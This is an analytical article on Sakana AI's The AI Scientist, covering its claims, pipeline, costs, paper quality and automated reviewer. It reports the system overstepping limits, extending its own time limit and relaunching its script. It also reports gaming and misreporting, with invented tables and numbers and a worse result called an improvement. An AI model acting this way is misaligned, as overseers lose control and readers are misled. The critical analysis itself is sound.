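# Sakana AI's The AI Scientist and the claim of fully automated research

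## What is The AI Scientist, and what did its makers claim for it?

The AI Scientist is a software system that carries out small machine-learning studies and writes them up as papers. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released it in August 2024 together with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. People supply a template containing a small working experiment, plotting code and a blank paper layout. The system then proposes ideas, changes the code to test them, runs the experiments, writes a paper about each idea and scores the paper with its own reviewing program. Its makers tried the first version, v1, in three areas: diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise; small language models; and "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has stopped improving on its training examples. Newer versions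 followed in 2025 and 2026.

### The makers

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI, named after the Japanese word for fish, in 2023. Jones co-invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Ha, the chief executive, has degrees in engineering science and mathematical finance, according to the University of Toronto's *David Ha named to Time100 AI 2025*. In 2018, he and the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote "World Models", a paper on agents that learn inside their own simulation of the world.

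*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described the system to other researchers. Of the paper's six authors, Chris Lu (Sakana AI and Oxford), Cong Lu (British Columbia) and Robert Tjarko Lange (Sakana AI) are joint first authors, and Jakob Foerster, who leads a group at Oxford, Jeff Clune (British Columbia) and Ha are joint senior authors. Sakana AI published its own announcement the same month, and its wording differs from the paper's in a few places that matter. Ha's personal statements are fewer and mostly later.

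### Some terms

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to estimate the probability of the next token (roughly, the next word) given the tokens before it. In symbols, it models p(x_t | x_<t; θ), where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. To write, the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. Computer code is also text, so the model can write it in the same way.

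On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that sends the model instructions, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results to it. To get better work from the same model, agent builders can prompt it to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought) or to criticise and revise its own draft (self-reflection). The AI Scientist uses both techniques throughout and edits code through Aider, an existing open-source coding assistant.

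Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which select papers through peer review. Several other researchers score each submitted paper under the conference's guidelines, and an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the main conference. They accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference does, so a workshop paper is a lesser achievement than a main-conference paper at the same event.

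An open-ended process has no fixed goal and keeps producing new things by building on its own earlier results, as biological evolution does. An ordinary search has a target and eventually ends, as when a program tries different settings for a neural network until the score stops rising. The AI Scientist keeps its earlier results in an archive, a growing list of ideas that is included in the language model's input when it generates the next one.

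### The claims of August 2024

Lu and colleagues called their system the "first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery". People had tried to automate discovery since at least the early 1970s, with programs such as DENDRAL in chemistry and the Automated Mathematician, and by 2024 researchers were using language models to brainstorm, code and help write manuscripts. Lu and colleagues thought the field still lacked a system that carried out the whole research process without people confining it to a narrow, hand-designed search.

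The claim to be "first" depends heavily on writing papers. The AI Scientist's makers acknowledged that FunSearch, which finds mathematical results by searching over programs, and GNoME, which looks for new materials, had already made discoveries in restricted domains, but neither system writes papers. The makers had sensible reasons for caring about papers. People can learn from reading a paper, a paper can describe almost any kind of study, and conference reviewing offers a standard way to judge it. But this focus makes the paper both the system's product and the main evidence that the system discovered anything.

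"Fully automatic" also needs qualifying, because v1 modifies code that already works, and people wrote or adapted that code. Sakana AI listed "writing any necessary code" among the steps that the system automates, but the body of the paper says that v1 starts from "a broad research direction and a simple initial codebase". The paper also describes v1 as a pipeline for "end-to-end paper generation", which is narrower than discovery.

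Lu and colleagues' most widely repeated claim was probably that the system could produce a paper for less than $15, most of it fees for calling the language models. They also wrote that it could produce hundreds of "interesting, medium-quality papers" in a week. They took this as a sign that the system could "democratize research", meaning make it more accessible, and speed up scientific progress.

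The authors also made two claims about quality. They reported that their automated reviewer, a language-model program that scores papers by a conference's guidelines, achieves "near-human performance", based on a test against past conference decisions. They then reported that the system can produce papers above the acceptance threshold of a top machine-learning conference "as judged by our automated reviewer". The evidence of August 2024 included no decisions by a conference's human reviewers on the generated papers, so the second claim can be no more reliable than the automated reviewer.

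The system then enters an open-ended loop, adding finished papers and their reviews to the archive and building on them "just as in the human scientific community". Lu and colleagues qualified this claim in the paper with "in principle", but Sakana AI omitted the qualifier in its announcement and wrote that the process "is repeated". For the reported experiments, the researchers generated new ideas without waiting for the evaluations of earlier papers so that they could run more work in parallel. They saw no drop in average review scores. Learning from its own finished research was therefore part of the system's design but had yet to produce results.

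The abstract of the 2024 paper announced the beginning of a new era "in scientific discovery in machine learning". The company dropped the reference to machine learning and called it "a new era in scientific discovery". This wider claim rests on a forecast, also made in the paper, that the same approach should work in biology or physics, given an adequate way to run experiments automatically. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presented the system in *Nature*, has "AI research" in its title where the 2024 paper had "open-ended scientific discovery". Its abstract still refers to automating "the entire scientific process".

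### The authors' reservations

The paper's limitations section is much more cautious than its abstract. Lu and colleagues advised readers not to take the scientific content of the generated papers "at face value", and to treat them as "hints of promising ideas" for practitioners to follow up. They warned that the system may implement an idea wrongly in a way that is difficult to catch. It also runs too few experiments to reach the rigour of a normal conference paper, and its comparisons are often unfair. Occasionally it makes critical errors in evaluating results, and in rare cases it invents them. They recommended checking the code by hand before trusting the numbers.

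This advice is hard to reconcile with "fully automatic scientific discovery", at least if a discovery is something people have good reason to believe. The pipeline ran from idea to finished paper, and people had to check afterwards whether the paper was right. Human papers need checking too, and Lu and colleagues put the system at about the level of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not know enough to explain why it worked. But a researcher at that level has a supervisor whose judgement is part of how the research gets done, so full automation would have to cover the supervisor's role as well. Lu and colleagues even suggested what a supervisor might tell The AI Scientist to do next with one of its papers.

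The system's makers expected its reliability to improve "dramatically" along with the underlying language models. They wrote that it was good at building on established ideas such as diffusion models and Transformers, but that it was "an open question" whether systems of this kind could propose paradigm-shifting ones. Their examples were the next Transformer architecture and a concept as fundamental as information theory. The 2024 experiments could hardly have settled the question, since each run began from a small existing experiment on a topic that people had picked.

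The authors' other reservations concern misuse and accidents. Cheap papers could swamp the volunteers who review for conferences, and reviewers who handed their work to the automated reviewer could make reviews worse and more biased. The authors therefore wanted people to label any paper or review that is substantially AI-generated. They also worried about a future version with access to "cloud labs", where robots carry out biology experiments. If asked to make novel and interesting biological materials, it might make a dangerous virus or poison without its overseer intending it to.

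### What the system was for

The most modest stated goal is to save researchers time. Scientists often have more ideas than they can pursue, and Lu and colleagues asked whether The AI Scientist could take a first look at all of them. The warning against taking its results at face value matters less for this use, because a researcher looking for hints will check the good ones anyway.

More ambitiously, the makers of The AI Scientist hoped to use their process to produce "self-improving AI in a closed-loop system", built on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They also suggested that the system might do research on its own code. Aider, running on language models, had already written significant portions of the project's code.

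Both texts also describe a more distant prospect, a "fully AI-driven scientific ecosystem" with AI researchers, reviewers, area chairs and entire conferences. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Sakana AI thought this would diminish the human scientist. Lu and colleagues wrote that scientists would adapt and take on more ambitious goals, and Sakana AI's announcement said that their role would "move up the food chain". Both texts are rather vague about what people would then do. The obvious candidates are choosing the questions and deciding which answers to believe, but The AI Scientist is already supposed to choose research directions, and for the checking Lu and colleagues proposed an automated verifier that would try to reproduce results independently.

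### Evolution, constraints and David Ha

The idea generator in v1 borrows from evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate solutions through repeated variation and selection. A classic evolutionary algorithm varies candidates randomly, by flipping a bit or slightly changing a number, and most of the changes are useless. Lu and colleagues used the language model as the "mutation operator". The program shows the model the archive of earlier ideas and prompts it for an interesting new one, so each variation draws on what the model has learned about machine learning. In the full design, review scores from completed papers can also inform the next round. The evolutionary framing is not Ha's alone, since all six authors signed the paper and Clune had published a programme for "AI-generating algorithms" in 2019.

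Ha's own contribution to it is an argument about scarcity that predates the company. In a November 2021 interview, TWIML AI's *The Benefit of Bottlenecks in Evolving Artificial Intelligence with David Ha*, he suggested that the kind of bottleneck that shaped biological evolution could also help in training neural networks. In a talk in Tokyo on 26 October 2026, of which Sakana AI (2026) published an edited record in Japanese, he told the audience that intelligence arises from constraints. About ten years earlier, he had set a program to design a simulated two-legged robot, with limits on its size and energy use. The program produced a small machine that walked like an insect. Without constraints, it produced a giant robot with no brain that toppled over toward the goal. Ha uses this one anecdote about a toy task to support a broad thesis, that more computing power and data are not the only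 way forward and that a Japanese company with limited resources should try another.

His second theme is collective intelligence. He said in the same talk that intelligence lies in the school of fish, not in the single fish. A human research community fits that description fairly well, with many limited individuals building on one another's papers, and the authors named it as the model for the archive and its reviews.

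Sakana AI traces The AI Scientist to LLM-Squared, an earlier 2024 project with Oxford and Cambridge. In that project, a language model wrote candidate algorithms for preference optimisation, the stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. Over successive generations, this produced an algorithm called DiscoPOP. Sakana AI says the work convinced it that AI models had become powerful enough to start doing research on improving themselves. But people had defined the project's objective in advance. Lu and colleagues counted LLM-Squared among the approaches still constrained by a rigid search space and objective, and they built The AI Scientist to try to remove that constraint.

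In June 2026 Sakana AI gathered this line of work into a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves the process by which it gets better, then uses the improved process to go further. The lab plans a loop in which language models designed from the start to act as agents power an AI Scientist, which then builds better models of that kind. Sakana AI wants to do this with little computing power, which it presents as a necessity for Japan. It also said that, in its two years of experience, self-modifications had passed benchmarks and then failed in deployment, and agents had found shortcuts around the constraints that people had given them.

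Ha has spoken more cautiously than the 2024 announcement did. In 2025, after workshop reviewers had accepted a paper by a later version, he told *Time* that the result showed "promising early signs of progress" towards a new era of science. According to the University of Toronto, he added that his team would be cautious about claiming that AI can legitimately produce significant research. In September 2026, Sakana AI (2026) also hedged, writing that major breakthroughs in AI probably remain to be found and that the next might come from recursive self-improvement or "somewhere else".

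In the October talk, Ha described the planned self-improvement loop, in which the AI Scientist would refine the company's own models. He also recalled that researchers in 1990 drew the figures for their papers by hand and pasted them in, and said that AI scientists now write papers with humans.

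## How does it turn a code template into a paper for about $15?

A run of v1 starts from a template that a person has prepared. According to the instructions that Lu and colleagues published with their code, the template contains the experiment, the plotting code, a description of the task, one or two seed ideas as examples, and a paper layout in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine-learning researchers use. The person also prepares the data and runs the unmodified experiment once to give the system a baseline for its changes. Anyone who lacks seed ideas can have the model generate a few without examples and keep the best one or two. Lu and colleagues also tell users to replace the layout's citations with ones that suit their topic.

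This is a fair amount of research work. Before v1 does anything, someone has chosen the topic, the data and the measure of success, and has got the code running. For the three templates in the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues adapted existing open-source projects:

- The diffusion template trains small models to generate points on a plane that together form a shape, such as a pair of crescents or a dinosaur. It estimates how far the generated points are from the real distribution.
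- The language template, based on a project called NanoGPT, trains a small Transformer to predict the next character in Shakespeare and in two other collections of text.
- The grokking template trains a small Transformer on arithmetic with remainders and counts the training steps it needs before it gets every unseen example right.

Other people have since contributed templates for topics such as earthquake prediction and the spread of infectious disease. A template can cover almost any topic, as long as the whole experiment runs as code.

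### From idea to finished paper

The AI Scientist first prompts a language model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a ..." and propose the next idea. The prompt includes the template's code, all the ideas so far and a warning that no other data will be available. The model responds with a title, an outline of the experiment and its own ratings, from 1 to 10, of how interesting, feasible and novel the idea is. It then has up to three rounds to refine the idea.

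The model is instructed to give its ideas "cautious and realistic" ratings, but it rates them too highly. Lu and colleagues printed the ideas from one grokking run, which began with a seed idea about changing the batch size (the number of examples the network processes at a time) during training. The seed idea is rated 6, 4 and 4, while the first six ideas that Claude Sonnet 3.5 added have no rating below 7. Those six are sensible but rather mechanical variations: changing the size of the model, changing the optimiser, biasing the training data, adding noise.

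The model then checks whether the idea is novel. It can make up to ten searches of Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and it receives the abstracts of the top ten results each time. Its instructions are to be a harsh critic and to call an idea novel if, after enough searching, it has found no paper that overlaps significantly. A badly worded search therefore counts in the idea's favour, because it can miss overlapping papers. The model that judges the idea also proposed it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed 146 of its 154 ideas, and GPT-4o passed all 51 of its ideas on grokking. Beel et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran v1 independently and found that it passed well-known ideas as novel.

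The coding assistant Aider then receives the idea and the baseline results, plans up to five experiments and edits the experiment script for the first one. Separate software runs the edited script. If the script crashes or runs for more than two hours, the software returns the error to Aider to fix, with up to four attempts per experiment. When an experiment works, Aider writes up the results in the style of a lab journal, revises its plan and moves on to the next.

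For one diffusion paper, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed splitting the network into two parallel branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail, with a learned weighting between them that changes as the noise is removed. Aider replaced the template's single network with two and added a small third network to set the weights. After some poor early results, it reworked that third network. It also made the code output the weights so that it could plot how they changed, which the original plotting script couldn't do.

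Results can change the next experiment, but they can't end the project. In their *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues describe v1 as carrying out its plan "in linear order". It drops an idea if the idea fails the novelty check or the code never works. A human researcher would probably also drop ideas quite often because the results were dull, but v1 has no step for that.

After the experiments, Aider edits the plotting script and adds a description of each figure to its notes. Version 1 couldn't process images, so it wrote these descriptions without seeing the figures.

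Aider then fills in the paper layout one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, with the earlier sections in its input. It criticizes its own work once per section. Its instructions are to use only real results from the notes and figures. Lu and colleagues tightened this instruction after the system made up a whole table of extra tests because an early prompt required them in every paper.

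The system writes the related-work section last because it depends on another literature search. It has up to 20 rounds to find papers worth citing, and for each one it writes a short note on where and how to cite it. The software copies the bibliographic entry from the database, so the model can't garble it. A final pass cuts repetition, since the first drafts tend to be long-winded. The system then compiles the paper in LaTeX, and Aider gets up to five rounds to correct any errors. The automated reviewer then scores the paper, which costs another 25 to 50 cents.

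### What a paper costs

Lu and colleagues ran each of the three templates with four language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each run produced 50 new ideas in addition to the seed ideas and took about 12 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The twelve runs add up to about six days, which matches the team's report of using one such machine for about a week.

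They reported the results separately for each template. Added together, they look like this:

| Model | Ideas | Passed novelty check | Experiments finished | Papers | Reported cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | about $750 | about $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | about $900 | about $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | about $30 | about $0.33 |
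| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | about $360 | about $5 |

The claim of "less than $15 per paper" holds for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on all three templates, the most expensive being language modelling at about $12.50. GPT-4o didn't meet that figure on any of them. Its main problem was LaTeX. It finished the experiments for 69 ideas but produced only 45 papers that compiled. If all 69 had compiled at no extra cost, they would have cost about $13 each.

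The very low figure for DeepSeek Coder is based on a loose definition of a "completed" paper. Lu and colleagues counted any manuscript that compiled, and those from DeepSeek Coder and Llama often lacked sections or results. After reading through the output, they judged Claude's papers the best.

With Claude, most of the ideas that failed did so at the experiment stage. Of the 146 ideas that passed the novelty check, 63 (43%) never got through their experiments. Language modelling did worst, with only 20 of 50 ideas getting through. Beel et al. had similar results on a much smaller scale, with coding errors causing 5 of their 12 experiments to fail. The $9 figure includes spending on failed ideas, because it is the cost of the whole run divided by the number of papers produced.

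The $15 almost certainly doesn't cover the hardware. Lu and colleagues called the cost of computing the experiments "negligible" beside the fees for the language models, but they didn't say whether their totals include it. Each DeepSeek run cost about $10 in total and used eight H100s for 12 hours, or 96 chip-hours. If the $10 included the hardware, an H100 would have cost at most about ten cents an hour, which is far too little.

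The paper gives no price for hardware. Assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, each run would need $240 of hardware, nearly as much as the fees for Claude. Including hardware would raise the cost per paper from $9 to about $18 with Claude, from $20 to about $36 with GPT-4o, and from 33 cents to about $8 with DeepSeek.

But someone repeating the work probably wouldn't have to pay this much. Lu and colleagues noted that their experiments left the H100s underused and would take about as long on cheaper chips. At 50 cents an hour, the hardware would add less than $2 to the cost of each Claude paper. It is therefore reasonable to call the hardware cost "negligible" for cheaper chips, but not for the H100s they used. Either way, a paper costs tens of dollars at most.

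These figures exclude the time people spent building the templates and the time needed to check the code and results before relying on them. An hour of a researcher's time could easily cost more than the $9 or the $18.

### Fifty ideas before the first result

In the reported runs, the model generated its ideas without waiting for reviews of earlier papers, so the archive contained only ideas and the model's own ratings of them. The model could use the archive to avoid repeating itself within a run, but not to learn which directions had worked. If a change to the learning rate turned out to speed up grokking, no later idea in that run could build on it. Within each project, the model could use the result of one experiment to change its plan for the next, for up to five experiments.

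The steady review scores suggest that this shortcut did little harm, but they also raise doubts about the larger idea. If papers written without feedback score as well as papers written with it, the feedback wasn't contributing much that the automated reviewer could detect. The authors also found that different runs, and even different models, often came up with very similar ideas. They suggested letting the system follow up its best ideas, or giving it recent papers as a source of new ones. An open-ended process would need something like this, and v1 had only shown that it could produce long lists of variations on a starting point.

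### What the system did unasked

Aider sometimes wrote code that did things nobody had requested. In one run, Aider added a command that made the experiment script relaunch itself, and the processes multiplied until someone stopped them. In another, the edited code saved a copy of the neural network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In several cases, an experiment exceeded its time limit and Aider tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

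Some of the surprises were welcome. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and The AI Scientist fixed the error in every run that produced a paper.

The researchers blamed the trouble on "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that v1 did very little to keep the code it ran from affecting the rest of the computer. They recommended running the system inside a container (a common kind of sandbox), blocking its internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and capping its storage. The instructions published with the code repeat the warning but leave the safeguards to the user.

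According to the paper, the relaunch command was in the experiment file, which Aider is there to edit. Sakana AI's announcement was more colourful. Under the heading "Bloopers", it described the system as trying to "increase its chance of success" by "modifying and launching its own execution script", which makes it sound as if the program was tampering with the machinery that controls it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took the episode as a small example of what AI safety researchers had long predicted. In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, published within days of the release, he summed up the incidents as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself." He was referring to instrumental convergence, the theory that an agent with almost any goal will tend to seek resources and resist limits, because both help it achieve that goal. He didn't think v1 was dangerous and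 called the episode a "harmless toy example", but he was alarmed that people were letting a system write and run its own code without any sandbox.

He also quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg, who was less sure about the theory. Sandberg thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was doing when it changed the time limit. He worried mainly about habits, arguing that computer security had developed the same way, with capability first and safety added later as an expensive repair.

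In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the system in some depth and was unimpressed. Koppel says that Aider works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, and that removing the time limit is an obvious fix if the error is that time ran out. Alexander agreed that this was a predictable result of how people had set up the system and did not involve malice or a real attempt to gain resources.

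Koppel's explanation seems right for the time limit. The experiment prompt printed in the paper doesn't mention a limit or forbid changing it, and the software reports a timeout to Aider the same way it reports a crash. The relaunching may well have a similarly mundane cause. The prompt states that "we will run the command" after each change and then, in capitals, that the change must use this command format. A model could easily misread that as a request to put the command in the script. The terabyte of saved networks didn't help the experiment and looks like bad programming.

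Even so, a time limit that a program can edit doesn't limit the program, whatever the reason for the edit. Cong Lu and Clune returned to this subject two years later in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that found unexpected ways around their designers' intentions. They and their colleagues concluded that a capable system will exploit any loophole its surroundings leave open, and that it could learn to do so in automated laboratories and peer-review pipelines. Many of their cases involve systems trained repeatedly to maximise a score, which gives them time to learn to use a loophole. Nothing in v1 trained the language model on the outcome of its experiments, so it couldn't get better at evading limits from one run to the next. A version that learned from its own review scores would be more exposed to the problem.

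Alexander had a different worry about the episode. People once thought that an AI editing its own code to remove restrictions would be a clear warning sign. Now one has done it, the explanation is boring, and he suspects it will be boring every time.

Besides runaway scripts, Lu and colleagues warned that a future version could make a virus in an automated biology laboratory, and that a system asked for new and interesting software could produce malware. They called on machine-learning researchers to make it an immediate priority to learn how to keep this sort of exploration safe. A container and a storage cap wouldn't be enough, because they protect the computer that runs the experiments, whereas a virus or malware does its harm after someone has taken it out of the sandbox and used it.

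## How good were the papers and the automated reviewer that scored them?

Lu and colleagues examined one generated paper in detail, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", the two-branch diffusion paper described above. They presented it as a representative sample with both strengths and shortcomings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had rated the idea 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty.

### One paper up close

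The 11-page paper evaluates the new network by the template's own distance measure, an estimated KL divergence (lower is better). On the dinosaur shape, the new network cut this from 0.989 to 0.862, a 12.8% improvement. The researchers found that the paper's main numbers exactly matched the experiment logs. But on the pair of crescents, the divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and v1 reported this slightly worse result as a "3.3% improvement".

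That mistake is easy to spot from those two numbers, but the flaw in the method is harder to see. One branch is supposed to receive an enlarged version of the input so that it can pick up local detail. The code turns each point's two coordinates into four numbers but passes only the first two to the branch. Each of those is a weighted mix of the original coordinates, so the enlargement achieves nothing.

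The network got better at drawing dinosaurs, but probably not for the reason given in the paper. Lu and colleagues suspected that v1 had built a mixture of experts, a common design in which a small network sets how much weight each of several specialised networks gets. They would have advised v1 to investigate that next. The gain might also come from the new network's size, since it has two branches where the baseline had one. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that v1 has trouble running comparisons that control for the number of parameters.

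The paper also has smaller problems. It lists V100 chips as the hardware, but the experiments ran on H100s, and v1 had no information about which chips were used. It cites only nine sources and labels some results "Run 2", a name left over from the logs.

The automated reviewer gave the paper 5 overall and recommended rejection. Its complaints were reasonable but generic: simple datasets, little theory, heavy computation, and too few tests of individual design choices. It receives only the text, so it couldn't have checked the hardware, but it also missed the crescents. Lu and colleagues credit it with asking about the enlargement step, although that question isn't in the review they printed. The printed review does include a question about an "autoencoder aggregator", which doesn't appear in the printed code changes. The term may have come from the sample review in the reviewer's prompt,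 but that is a guess.

Lu and colleagues' verdict that v1 performs like an early-stage researcher seems fair, if slightly generous, on the evidence of this paper. The system had a sensible idea, got it running and improved it after poor early results. But it reported a worsening from 0.090 to 0.093 as an improvement, a mistake most beginners would avoid.

### What scores did the papers get?

The automated reviewer uses the scale of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A 6 on that scale means "Weak Accept" and is roughly the average score of an accepted paper. Of the ten papers Lu and colleagues showcased, five scored 5, two scored 4 and three scored 3.

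The averages for whole runs were lower. Claude's papers averaged 3.82 on diffusion, 4.05 on language modelling and 3.44 on grokking, while Llama's averaged between 2.0 and 2.3. The highest score in any of the twelve runs was 6, which only Claude's diffusion run reached.

The claim that v1 can produce papers that "exceed the acceptance threshold" depends on one run out of twelve, and the best score in that run only equals the threshold. The claim is defensible if "can" means that it happened at least once among 290 papers, but a reader of the abstract would probably expect more. None of the ten papers that Lu and colleagues chose to show reached a score of 6.

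The scores also don't reflect some serious faults. "StyleFusion", a language-modelling paper that scored 5, trains the model to recognise styles of writing, but the style labels appear to be random. Another paper with a 5, on speeding up grokking with extra training data, has no related-work section. Some other language-modelling projects got impressive results by accidentally letting the model see the characters it was supposed to predict.

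Other papers were better. One found that two ways of setting a network's initial weights led to much faster grokking than the defaults. Lu and colleagues called this a basic investigation with an interesting result, which is about what one would hope for from an inexpensive first look at an idea.

### How well did the reviewer predict real decisions?

The automated reviewer is GPT-4o with a fairly elaborate set of instructions. Software extracts the paper's text and gives it to the model with the NeurIPS guidelines and one sample review. The model writes a review with scores and a verdict, then revises it over five rounds of self-reflection. It produces five reviews this way, then acts as area chair and combines them into a meta-review. Self-reflection and the sample review each added about two percentage points of accuracy. Collecting five reviews instead of one made little difference to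 it, though it can make the scores less erratic.

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, another leading conference, and compared its decisions with the conference's. Their human baseline came from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged the same sample of submissions.

| | Human committees | GPT-4o's own verdict | GPT-4o, accepting scores of 6 and up |
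|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 70% | 66% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The 70% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Rejecting every paper would have been right 59% of the time, and GPT-4o rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Because its verdicts were so strict, Lu and colleagues set them aside and counted any paper it scored 6 or higher as accepted. This lowered plain accuracy but raised balanced accuracy to 0.65, practically the same as the human figure.

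They also called the reviewer's F1 score "superhuman". F1 combines the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving papers that were accepted. It tends to rise when more of the papers deserve acceptance, and that proportion was higher in the ICLR sample than in the human committees' sample. With the error rates in the table, human committees would have scored about 0.56 on the ICLR papers, almost the same as the automated reviewer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrongly accepted 95% of the rejected papers, yet its F1 of 0.55 still beat the human committees' original score, so the measure isn't worth much here.

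Two human reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14, while the automated score had a correlation of 0.18 with the human average. Lu and colleagues concluded that the automated reviewer agrees with the average human more closely than individual humans agree with each other. This is true, but the comparison favors the automated reviewer because an average is less noisy than a single score and therefore easier to match. If any two human reviewers' scores correlate at r, one reviewer's score should correlate with the average of k others at r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r). For r = 0.14 and k = 3, that is 0.21, slightly higher than the automated reviewer's 0.18.

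### Weak points in the test

The human and automated figures come from different papers at different conferences. In their later *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues conceded that the comparison "is not exact". They explained that ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference to publish all its decisions, and that the NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one of its kind. This is a good reason for using the comparison, but the "near-human" claim still needs a wide margin of error.

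The researchers had the original submissions of rejected papers but only the final versions of accepted ones, which authors could improve after reading their reviews. This probably also helped the automated reviewer, since some of what it recognised as quality may have been polish added after acceptance.

GPT-4o might also have seen the 2022 papers and their reviews in training. Lu and colleagues found that language models couldn't complete old reviews word for word from their opening lines, which makes outright memorisation unlikely. A later version of the reviewer scored only three points lower in balanced accuracy on papers newer than its training data, so prior exposure is probably a minor issue. A more serious problem is that the reviewer can't see figures, since many machine-learning papers present their main evidence in plots. Unlike human reviewers, it also can't ask the authors questions.

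The automated reviewer rejects fewer good papers than the human committees do, but it accepts more bad ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers are good, meaning that the conference would accept them. The reviewer would accept about 12 of those 20 (61%) and about 25 of the other 80 (31%), so only about a third of the 37 papers it accepted would be good. Human committees with the error rates in the table would accept about 23 papers, and about 41% of those would be good.

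The general formula for the share of deserved acceptances is

(1 − FNR) × p / [(1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)],

where p is the share of papers that deserve acceptance and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. When good papers are rarer, the result gets much worse. If only 5 in 100 deserve acceptance, the reviewer still accepts about 33, and 3 of them are good. A system that turns out hundreds of mediocre papers is exactly where this would happen, so an acceptance from this reviewer is weak evidence that a generated paper is good.

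The automated reviewer was lenient, but it still seems to have rated v1's papers below the human papers that ICLR rejected. It gave a passing score to 31% of those rejected papers. All of v1's passing papers came from a single run of 38, out of 290 in total, so at most 13% passed, and that run's low average score means the real share was smaller.

Developers of rival automated reviewers have also tested the method, though they had some interest in seeing it do badly. *DeepReview* (2025) ran it on five models other than GPT-4o. They got between 45% and 57% of ICLR's 2024 decisions right, and between 41% and 61% of those from 2025. In *CycleResearcher* (2024), GPT-4o was right 53% of the time, compared with 75% for a single human reviewer, whose own score had presumably counted towards the decision. Giving every paper the same verdict would have produced almost exactly the same accuracy and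 F1 as GPT-4o in that test. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the model's raw verdicts are badly skewed and need a threshold chosen for each model.

Automated reviewing has since improved. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and a reviewer running on GPT-5.2 did better than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The study still recommends using such reviewers to complement human ones.

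### What happened when other people ran it?

Beel et al., from universities in Siegen and Singapore, ran the first thorough independent test of v1. They built a template for a simple film-recommendation program, trained on 100,000 ratings, and asked v1 to reduce the program's energy use. A third-year undergraduate handled the setup and ran the experiments with GPT-4o. v1 had twelve ideas to work on, including two seed ideas.

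The AI Scientist judged all twelve ideas to be novel. One of the seed ideas, "e-fold cross-validation", saves energy when testing a model, and papers on it already existed under that name. The system neither recognised the idea nor cited those papers. It was supposed to try values of e from 2 to 5 but kept it at 2, and it never reran the standard method for comparison. It then reported that e-fold gave better results than the standard method, which Beel et al. say is impossible by design.

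Five of the twelve experiments failed. The other seven each led to a paper, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In one, v1 claimed to have saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, even though memory use had gone up. The papers cited a median of five sources, mostly old ones, and at least one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

The automated reviewer rejected all seven papers but overlooked the missing sections and faulty results. It objected instead to the thin theory and the single small dataset, which the researchers had chosen. Even when such a reviewer makes the right decision, its reviews may be useless for finding out what is wrong with a paper.

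Beel et al. also gave the automated reviewer ten human papers, five of which had been accepted and five rejected. It rejected nine. Their account of its mistakes is inconsistent. They say that four of the nine were accepted papers, which would mean it agreed with the humans on six of the ten. But they also say that the only paper it accepted was one that humans had rejected, which would mean it turned down all five accepted papers and agreed on only four. Beel et al. were probably looking at GPT-4o's own verdicts, without the threshold of 6. Those verdicts would accept only one or two papers in such a sample, which would explain why the reviewer seems harsh here but was lenient in Lu and colleagues' main test.

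The language-model fees came to $42, or $6 a paper. The people involved spent 25 hours, about 3.5 hours a paper, building the template, thinking of seed ideas and checking the output, plus five hours on installation. Beel et al. estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a paper of similar quality. *Assessing the AI Scientist*, a short note from the Singapore group WING, mentions some positive uses but also weaknesses that "need much handholding".

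Given all this, their conclusion is surprisingly favourable. They compare the papers to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", yet call the system a significant leap forward, because almost nothing like it had existed a few years earlier. They regard its faults as technical hurdles that later systems will probably overcome. One can accept both judgements, since producing a complete paper for $6 was new in 2024 even though the paper was bad.

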